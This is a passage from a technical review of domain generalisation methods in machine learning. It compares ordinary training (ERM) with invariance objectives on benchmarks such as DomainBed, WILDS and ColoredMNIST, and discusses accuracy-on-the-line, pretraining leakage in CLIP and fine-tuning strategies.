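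The tests also cannot rule out a harsher shift. In ColoredMNIST, the correlation between colour and label reverses, and a classifier that uses every feature does much worse than one that ignores colour. Someone who expects such a reversal still has a reason to drop the affected feature. But the 16 tasks are evidence that ordinary changes of place or population seldom reverse correlations strongly enough to justify dropping such features by default.

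### Recognising activities from phone sensors

In the most extensive recent comparison, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) trained networks to recognise activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs from three seconds of a phone's motion data. In a cross-dataset test, they used six datasets that differ in people, devices and where people carried the phone. In a cross-position test, the same people carried the phone on the shin, thigh, waist or upper arm, and each position was a domain. Each domain in turn served as the test domain.

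One study varied three parts of the training pipeline separately. It compared ERM with 12 other objectives, random starting weights with four forms of pretraining without labels, and unmodified networks with three changes to the architecture. Combining these options with four networks, several hyperparameter settings and three random seeds took 410,400 experiments. The study used only data from the training domains to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training.

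No other objective beat ERM significantly in either test, and several were significantly worse across datasets. This agrees with DomainBed's finding six years earlier, on different data and with different networks. ERM++ was the best alternative across datasets, by 0.8 percentage points. It is an improved form of ordinary training that warms up the last layer, controls the fine-tuning of the rest and averages the network's parameters. The objectives tested included CORAL, GroupDRO, V-REx and risk distribution matching, but not IRM, EQRM or MBDG.

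The next table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one part of the pipeline changes and the rest stays as in plain ERM. The average covers all hyperparameter settings, including bad ones, so it measures how safe a change is without good tuning. TF-C pretraining, applied here to the training domains, aligns a signal with its frequencies. DDG (dynamic domain generalisation) changes the network so that it builds new filters for each input from a set of learned templates.

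| Change to plain ERM | Across datasets | Across positions |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | −7.0 | −1.0 |
| Risk distribution matching | −3.5 | +0.7 |
| CORAL | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| GroupDRO | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| ERM++ | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| TF-C pretraining | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| MixStyle | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| DDG | +1.2 | +1.1 |

DDG is the only change in the table that helps in both tests. DDG with tuned hyperparameters raised accuracy across datasets by 1.4 points, and TF-C pretraining raised accuracy across positions by 1.9 points. Both gains were significant.

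The benefit of DDG depends heavily on the network. DDG raised a transformer's score from 63.0% to 68.6% across datasets and from 43.8% to 50.3% across positions. But the transformer had been the weakest of the four networks in both tests, and DDG brought it roughly to the others' original level. Much of DDG's average gain may therefore come from improving one unsuitable network.

Combinations of changes did better than single ones. ERM++ with DDG reached 70.5% across datasets, 2.9 points above plain ERM. Across positions, the best combination added a second form of pretraining and reached 52.5%, a gain of 4.9 points. One convolutional network gained 5.8 points across positions from three combined changes, none of which had helped it alone.

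These gains are probably overestimated, because Napoli and Borin ranked the combinations by their accuracy on the test domains. Even if all 260 combinations of objective, pretraining and architecture were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best would be expected to score about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The evidence for DDG is stronger, because it appears in all ten of the best combinations across datasets and in nine of the ten best across positions.

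Model selection was again a bottleneck. For the ten best combinations that changed all three parts, Napoli and Borin compared the stopping point chosen on training domains with the one that gave the highest test accuracy in the same training run:

| Average gain over plain ERM | Across datasets | Across positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping point chosen on training domains | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |
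| Best stopping point for the test domain | 4.3 points | 7.6 points |

Validation on the training domains reportedly recovers 53% and 26% of the available gain. A better selection rule could recover some of the rest, but not all of it, because each network was evaluated every 100 steps for 10,000 steps, and the highest of 100 test scores is partly luck.

### Whether few domains hide gains in the tail

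Eastwood and colleagues reply to such results that datasets with four or six domains cannot meaningfully show gains in the tail of the risk distribution. DomainBed's design supports their point even more strongly than the small number of domains does. Each network is tested only on the one domain held out from its training, so the four scores on PACS come from four different networks and cannot be used to compute a quantile of any one predictor's risk distribution.

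The published scores allow a rougher check of whether a method helps most where the test domain is hard. For each method, the table averages the lowest accuracy on each of the five datasets and gives the difference from the same average for ERM, in percentage points.

| Method | Lead over ERM, all domains | Lead, hardest domains | Lead, hardest domains, test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQRM | +0.8 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
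| CORAL | +1.3 | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| V-REx | −1.4 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| GroupDRO | −2.6 | −0.8 | −1.5 |

EQRM's lead doubles in the hardest domains, as its defenders would expect, but is still less than two standard errors. CORAL has the same lead in these domains, although its objective does not involve the tail of the risks. With test-domain validation, EQRM's lead disappears. GroupDRO optimises for the worst case but does worse than ERM in the hardest domains under both validation rules.

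The reply therefore explains why DomainBed is a poor test of EQRM, but the scores show no clear sign of a hidden gain. With three training domains, EQRM also fits its distribution to only three risks, so its lead did not come from an accurate quantile estimate. EQRM did have lower tail risk in the iWildCam tests, but they did not control for its extra training.

The reply is weaker for IRM and V-REx, which are meant to produce predictors that rely on invariant relations and so stay accurate in a domain where other relations change. If such a change occurs in a hidden domain, the predictor's accuracy there should show whether the method works, with no need to estimate a distribution.

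### Whether the shifts match the assumptions

The other defence is that the benchmarks contain the wrong shifts. If Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are right that only ColoredMNIST goes beyond covariate shift, the other datasets lack the shifts that IRM and equal-risk methods are designed to correct. In theory, these methods should then tie with ERM on PACS or Office-Home. IRM's success on ColoredMNIST with test-domain validation is also consistent with this explanation.

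But the theory does not predict the seven-point drop in accuracy on DomainNet. Differences in difficulty between domains may explain the drop for V-REx and GroupDRO. ERM correctly classifies 59.6% of photographs and 12.2% of quick drawings when each style is held out of training. If the drawings are also harder to fit in training, both methods put more weight on them, and V-REx can even raise the loss on photographs to make the risks more equal. IRM does not require equal risks, so its similar drop needs another explanation, perhaps that its penalty is hard to optimise.

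This defence does not apply to CORAL and MBDG, because they are meant for covariate shift. CORAL has the highest average of the methods in the EQRM paper, which fits the claim that methods do better when the shift matches their assumptions, but its lead is small and was even smaller in the earlier edition. Matching feature distributions fails when label frequencies differ between domains. The domains in Napoli and Borin's phone study contain the activities in equal proportions, yet CORAL still did not beat ERM there.

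Perhaps no method could have done much better on these datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked why a network trained on photographs should be able to recognise cartoons at all, and noted that nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy. The last-layer experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues, described earlier, suggest considerable room for improvement, but they used labels from the test domain.

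Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted whether the tasks were realistic. Someone who needs to classify cartoons can label a few cartoons, which is easier than finding an invariance that links them to photographs. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as better tests. A hospital can examine how shifts in its data arise, for example by scanning the same slides on two machines, and then choose a method whose assumption fits what it finds.

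## What large-scale pretraining changes, and which tests can still tell methods apart

On the DomainBed benchmark, no method reliably beat ordinary training (ERM). This may be because a model's accuracy in a new domain mostly follows its accuracy in the training domains. If so, whatever lowers the training risk also helps in new domains, and the benchmark cannot show any benefit from ignoring a spurious feature. Pretraining on web images complicates the comparison further, because the pretraining data may already include the supposedly new domain.

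### Accuracy at home and in new domains

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured how closely a model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution (its home accuracy) is related to its accuracy on data from a different distribution. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. The models also differed in hyperparameters, training time and amount of training data.

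They then plotted one accuracy against the other on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p). Gaussian EQRM applies the same function to α. The scale stretches the top of the range, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in new-domain accuracy that the line accounts for.

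| Training data and new data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, a later re-collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, also a re-collection | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite images and later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam and new cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam and new cameras, trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Training for longer, changing the hyperparameters or adding data from the same source only moved a model along the line. The fit is weak in the last row, where the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

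Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. The inputs of two classes are Gaussian around μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. The new domain multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, then shifts it by β in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(home accuracy).

The error is at most (β/(γσ)) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d) with probability 1 − δ. For example, if d = 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the error stays below 0.005 with 95% probability. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, accuracies of 90% and 99% in the home domain correspond to 81.5% and 94.8% in the new domain.

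The error is small because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. The random part of the shift therefore affects all classifiers about equally. A spurious feature breaks the assumption that the shift's direction is random, because the shift then acts on something the classifier has learned to use.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found no precise linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset. Among networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread considerably. These results fit MBDG's large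 gain over ERM on Camelyon17 and its small gain on FMoW, where the relation is tight.

The linear trend can also weaken under an apparently simple change. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that higher in-distribution accuracy can even go with lower accuracy elsewhere, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds, froze everything but the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Using ten seeds for each pairing of network and number of passes gave 1,000 classifiers. They produced 24,000 more by training 24 last layers at a time with an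 extra loss that pushes each to rely on different features.

For nearly every frozen network, longer retraining raised home accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the test hospital. The more varied classifiers showed the pattern more clearly. Their two accuracies rose together up to a point, after which one rose as the other fell. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

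They say this went unnoticed earlier because of the choice of models. When they plotted all ten frozen networks together, keeping only the classifiers retrained for ten passes, the inverse pattern disappeared because differences between the networks hid the trade-off within each one. Using different architectures does not solve the problem either, because they often rely on the same features.

When in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy trade off, selecting models by in-distribution accuracy will miss the ones that perform best out of distribution. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that no reliable method exists for finding those models without data from the test domain.

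Label errors are another possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label, can make the correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy negative. To fit a mislabelled image, a network has to use some detail that distinguishes it from the correctly labelled ones. This does little harm in the training domain, but a new domain may change many such details at once.

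The line can also help predict accuracy on new data, though this fails under similar conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), a follow-up, finds that how often two networks give the same answer also follows a line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a hospital could use it to estimate accuracy on its own unlabelled slides. But two networks that both rely on the background can agree and both be wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting accuracy on new data, reports that these methods fail on datasets whose subgroups involve a strong spurious correlation. When it tested five of them separately within each class of PACS, where no such correlation was present, the average rank correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79.

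### What a benchmark must change to reward dropping a feature

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well in the test domains. Such a benchmark cannot show the value of removing a spurious feature. They argue that a benchmark able to show this value should not have a strong positive correlation between home and new-domain accuracy.

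*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a related workshop paper, states that a test is suitable only if the correlation between the label and features that do not cause it reverses in the new domain, or if its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough.

The linear example shows how far a test domain must be from the training domains to tell methods apart. The table gives the risk of the ERM predictor (b = ½), trained on s = 1 and s = 3, and of three predictors that rely less on the effect X2.

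| b | Home risk | s = 4 | s = 10 | s = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 8.00 |

At s = 4, predictors with a lower home risk mostly have a lower risk in the new domain too, but at s = 30 the order is largely reversed. Dropping X2 entirely beats ERM only if s exceeds 6. The signal-to-noise ratio of X2 − X1 as an estimate of NY is 2/s, so it has to fall from 1 at the training average of s to below a third. Even at s = 30, a small weight on X2 is slightly better than none, so on a benchmark of this kind, reducing the weight can score better than removing the feature.

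Reversing the relationship between Y and X2 has a larger effect. If X2 = −Y + N2 in the new domain, with s = 1, the ERM predictor's risk rises to 5.75, while the causal predictor's stays at 2.

Salaudeen and colleagues report that most leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's article about the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), these include many datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. The article contrasts them with a chest-image dataset used to recognise a collapsed lung. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube does well on these patients but fails on untreated ones.

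However, a line alone does not prove that a benchmark is misspecified, because the line depends on which models are plotted. Suppose that several networks all use b = ½ and differ only in how accurately they read the two features from an image, which adds the same amount τ to a network's risk in every domain. Their home risk is 1 + τ and their risk at s = 10 is 3 + τ, so the points lie exactly on a line. But a network that reads the features equally well and ignores X2 would have a risk of 2 + τ at s = 10. Inferring misspecification from the line requires models that differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature, and Teney and colleagues found that a collection of ordinarily trained networks may not include them.

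"Misspecified" also means only that a benchmark is a poor test of whether a method removes spurious features. Users do face shifts such as new cameras and later satellite images, so it is still useful to know whether ERM handles them well. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritise benchmarks without the line. This selects tests on which ERM is likely to do badly, so success on them would show that a method works under such shifts, but not how common those shifts are.

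An average over a test set can also hide these shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of common benchmarks for groups of images on which models with higher home accuracy were less accurate. They found such groups, sometimes making up more than half of a test set. If higher home accuracy comes with a rise in accuracy from 60% to 90% on half of the images and a fall from 60% to 50% on the other half, overall accuracy still rises from 60% to 70%.

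A search like this will find some images with a negative relation even in random data. The evidence is stronger if the images have something in common, as Salaudeen and colleagues say theirs do, or if models that weren't used in the search also fail on them.

Whether a test separates the methods depends on the training domains as well as the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds another domain to ColoredMNIST. Accuracy in the worst domain remained far below the median when colour and label matched 70% of the time in the added domain, but the gap became much smaller, for the baseline methods too, when they matched 20% of the time.

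ERM trains on the pooled data, so what matters is how well each feature predicts the label across all the training domains. If colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in three domains, it predicts the label 80% of the time overall, better than the 75% for shape. If the rates are 90%, 80% and 20%, the overall figure for colour is 63%, so ERM should rely on shape. Including one training domain where the link between colour and label is reversed therefore removes most of the need for a special method, and a large pretraining collection might contain many such domains.

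### Keeping the features that pretraining supplied

Pretraining often raises accuracy on both the training distribution and shifted data without changing the relation between the two. Miller and colleagues found this for networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW, which stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On iWildCam, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet shows animals from more angles than iWildCam's training cameras do, but adds no such variety to FMoW's satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

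Fine-tuning can also damage what pretraining supplied. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares full fine-tuning, which adjusts every layer, with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer. If the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, fine-tuning never matches the new-domain accuracy of linear probing at any point in training. A small example shows how this happens:

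1. The correct label is x1 + x2, and pretraining has supplied a single feature h = x1 + x2. In the training domain, x2 is always zero.
2. The new last layer multiplies h by v, which starts at zero. Fine-tuning adjusts v and the weight of x1 within h. It gets no signal about the weight of x2, which stays at 1.
3. Gradient descent in small steps ends with v = 0.79 and a weight of 1.27 on x1. Their product is 1, so every training prediction is correct.
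4. In a new domain where x2 varies, the network multiplies it by 0.79 instead of 1.

Linear probing sets v = 1 and leaves h unchanged, which gives the right answer in both domains. The paper's remedy, LP-FT, starts with linear probing and then fine-tunes all layers. In the example, the second stage changes nothing because the error is already zero. In the paper's experiments, LP-FT changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning and was more accurate than either method alone, on both the training distribution and shifted data. Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on shifted data when the pretrained features were poor or the shifted data was very similar to the training data.

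LP-FT protects features that the training data do not activate, but it does not correct the weight on a feature that improves prediction on the training data, such as X2 in the linear example. Last-layer retraining corrects that weight only because it uses balanced data.

Weight averaging is another change to ordinary training that became common with pretrained networks. SWAD (2021) averages a network's weights from different points in one training run. DiWA (2022) averages the weights of networks trained in separate runs from the same pretrained weights.

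In the linear example, suppose randomness in training makes b vary around ½ with a standard deviation of 0.2. This adds 0.04(2 + s) to the expected risk, or 0.12 at s = 1 and 0.48 at s = 10, so instability raises the risk more in the new domain. Averaging ten independent runs cuts the added risk to a tenth in both domains, but b stays near ½, so the risk at s = 10 is still about 3.

HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, an undated leaderboard for the camera-trap dataset in DomainBed, provides some evidence on real images. It lists 60.7% for GMDG with a large pretrained network, and 65.0% when SWAD is added. CAR-FT, which fine-tunes a network pretrained on images and text, has 61.9%. ERM with the smaller ResNet-50 reached 47.2% in the original DomainBed study.

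The highest score in that part of the list, 69.6%, comes from combining CORAL with UniDG, which keeps adjusting the network on unlabelled test images and so is closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation. The list is second-hand, and its entries differ in both starting network and training method, so the increase of about 20 points since 2020 does not measure any objective's contribution. The two GMDG scores come closest to isolating the effect of a single change, weight averaging, which uses no information about domains.

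### Whether the test domain was in the pretraining data

CLIP, a network introduced in 2021, learns by matching images to their captions. It can then classify a picture by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", without training on the task. CLIP recognises drawings and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet. This might be because it learned to generalise from photographs to drawings, or because its training data from the web included drawings.

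Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these explanations by removing drawings and similar images from the training data. They started from LAION-200M, a set of about 200 million captioned web images without near-duplicates, and proceeded as follows:

1. They labelled 19,000 of these images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine textures, while renditions, such as sketches and paintings, have flat or simplified ones.
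2. They trained classifiers to recognise the two styles and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images assigned to a style belonged to it.
3. This yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They left out everything the classifiers could not assign with confidence.
4. They removed images of the wrong style from the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets in the same way.
5. They trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures of images.

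The table gives accuracy on the cleaned test sets. Each network saw a training set of 57 million images.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the network trained on a random sample, but it was no less accurate on natural images. For most rendition test sets, the ratio of the two networks' accuracies was around 0.4, and it stayed stable from 4 million to 57 million training images.

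Renditions are enough to explain the difference, even though the removal also took out the ambiguous images, which might have helped with renditions. The mixtures in the second and third rows also contain no ambiguous images, and their accuracy on renditions is slightly higher than the random sample's. If anything, the 17.8% figure is too high, because a precision of 98% would leave about a million images of other kinds among the 57 million.

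Some generalisation did occur, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes. Networks that had seen more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP generalises between styles to some extent, but much less than its usual scores suggest. They expect the same of larger models, extrapolating from a ratio that did not change over a fourteenfold range of dataset size.

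Removing copies of the test images is not enough to prevent this. An earlier study deleted training images that closely resembled test images and found that CLIP still did well, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. The test sets had a similar problem. The network trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on the original rendition test sets, about four points more than on the cleaned versions.

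The same concern applies to older benchmarks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that the usual way of testing domain generalisation may leak information about the test data. DomainBed's larger networks start from ImageNet weights. ImageNet has about 1.3 million labelled images, and the classifiers of Mayilvahanan and colleagues put 89% of them in the natural category. So a network tested on PACS photographs after training on art, cartoons and sketches has already learned from a great many photographs. Holding out sketches is a stricter test for a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains few renditions (about 1% on the same estimate), but not for one pretrained on the web.

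A model pretrained on millions of sketches is a good choice for someone who wants to classify sketches, because sketches are not an unseen domain for it. This leakage of the test domain into the pretraining data matters when people use the model's score on sketches to predict its accuracy in a domain that the web does not cover, such as slides from a hospital that has never published any.

### Adding an objective to a pretrained network

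Pretraining can supply features and examples from more domains, but fine-tuning still determines how much weight each feature gets, so an invariance penalty could help a pretrained network too. In the results described earlier, training against stain and scanner differences helped one pretrained tissue model and slightly harmed another. Adding IRM to Rank2Replace raised worst-group accuracy on data with known shortcuts.

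Whether IRM outperforms ERM on text depends on the shift. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares the two methods on three text datasets, with shortcuts created in three ways. When the shortcut was inverted in the test data, IRM was more accurate in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate.

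Suppose a share p of future texts has the inverted shortcut and the rest resemble the training data. IRM then has the higher average accuracy if p exceeds the loss divided by the sum of loss and gain. This threshold ranges from 4%, with the smallest loss and the largest gain, to 63%, with the largest loss and the smallest gain. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on an estimate of how often the shortcut will reverse, which the training data do not provide.

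IRM's advantage may also shrink as the training set grows. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares IRM with ERM on a version of ColoredMNIST. With 500 training images, IRM reached 72.0% in the new domain and ERM reached 69.0%. With 2,000 images, IRM reached 91.0% and ERM 90.0%. A network given only greyscale digits reached 93.0%, so the labels must be far less noisy than in the original dataset, which means ERM gains less from using colour. Both differences between IRM and ERM are within about two standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

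The same paper argues that methods of this kind suit datasets such as ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds, where the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between domains. Subtle shifts that affect many features at once, as in most of DomainBed, may not meet the conditions a learner needs to find and remove the spurious part.

Large networks pose another problem for objectives based on training risks. If a network classifies every training image correctly and with near-total confidence, its risk is close to zero in every training domain. The variance that V-REx penalises, the quantile that EQRM estimates and the slope that IRMv1 penalises are then close to zero too, whichever features the network uses. These objectives can still affect the path of training, or its result if training stops before the fit is perfect. Noisy labels delay a near-perfect fit, which is one reason penalties have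 more effect on the original ColoredMNIST than they might on clean photographs.

Model-based training is less exposed to this problem, because predictions for originals and redrawn copies can differ even if the network classifies every original correctly. If pretraining has already made the network insensitive to stain, the divergence stays below the margin and the multiplier λ falls to zero, which reduces MBDG to ERM. A hospital that fine-tunes a pretrained network with MBDG can therefore use λ to check whether the constraint still affects training, though only for the stains that its model G can produce.
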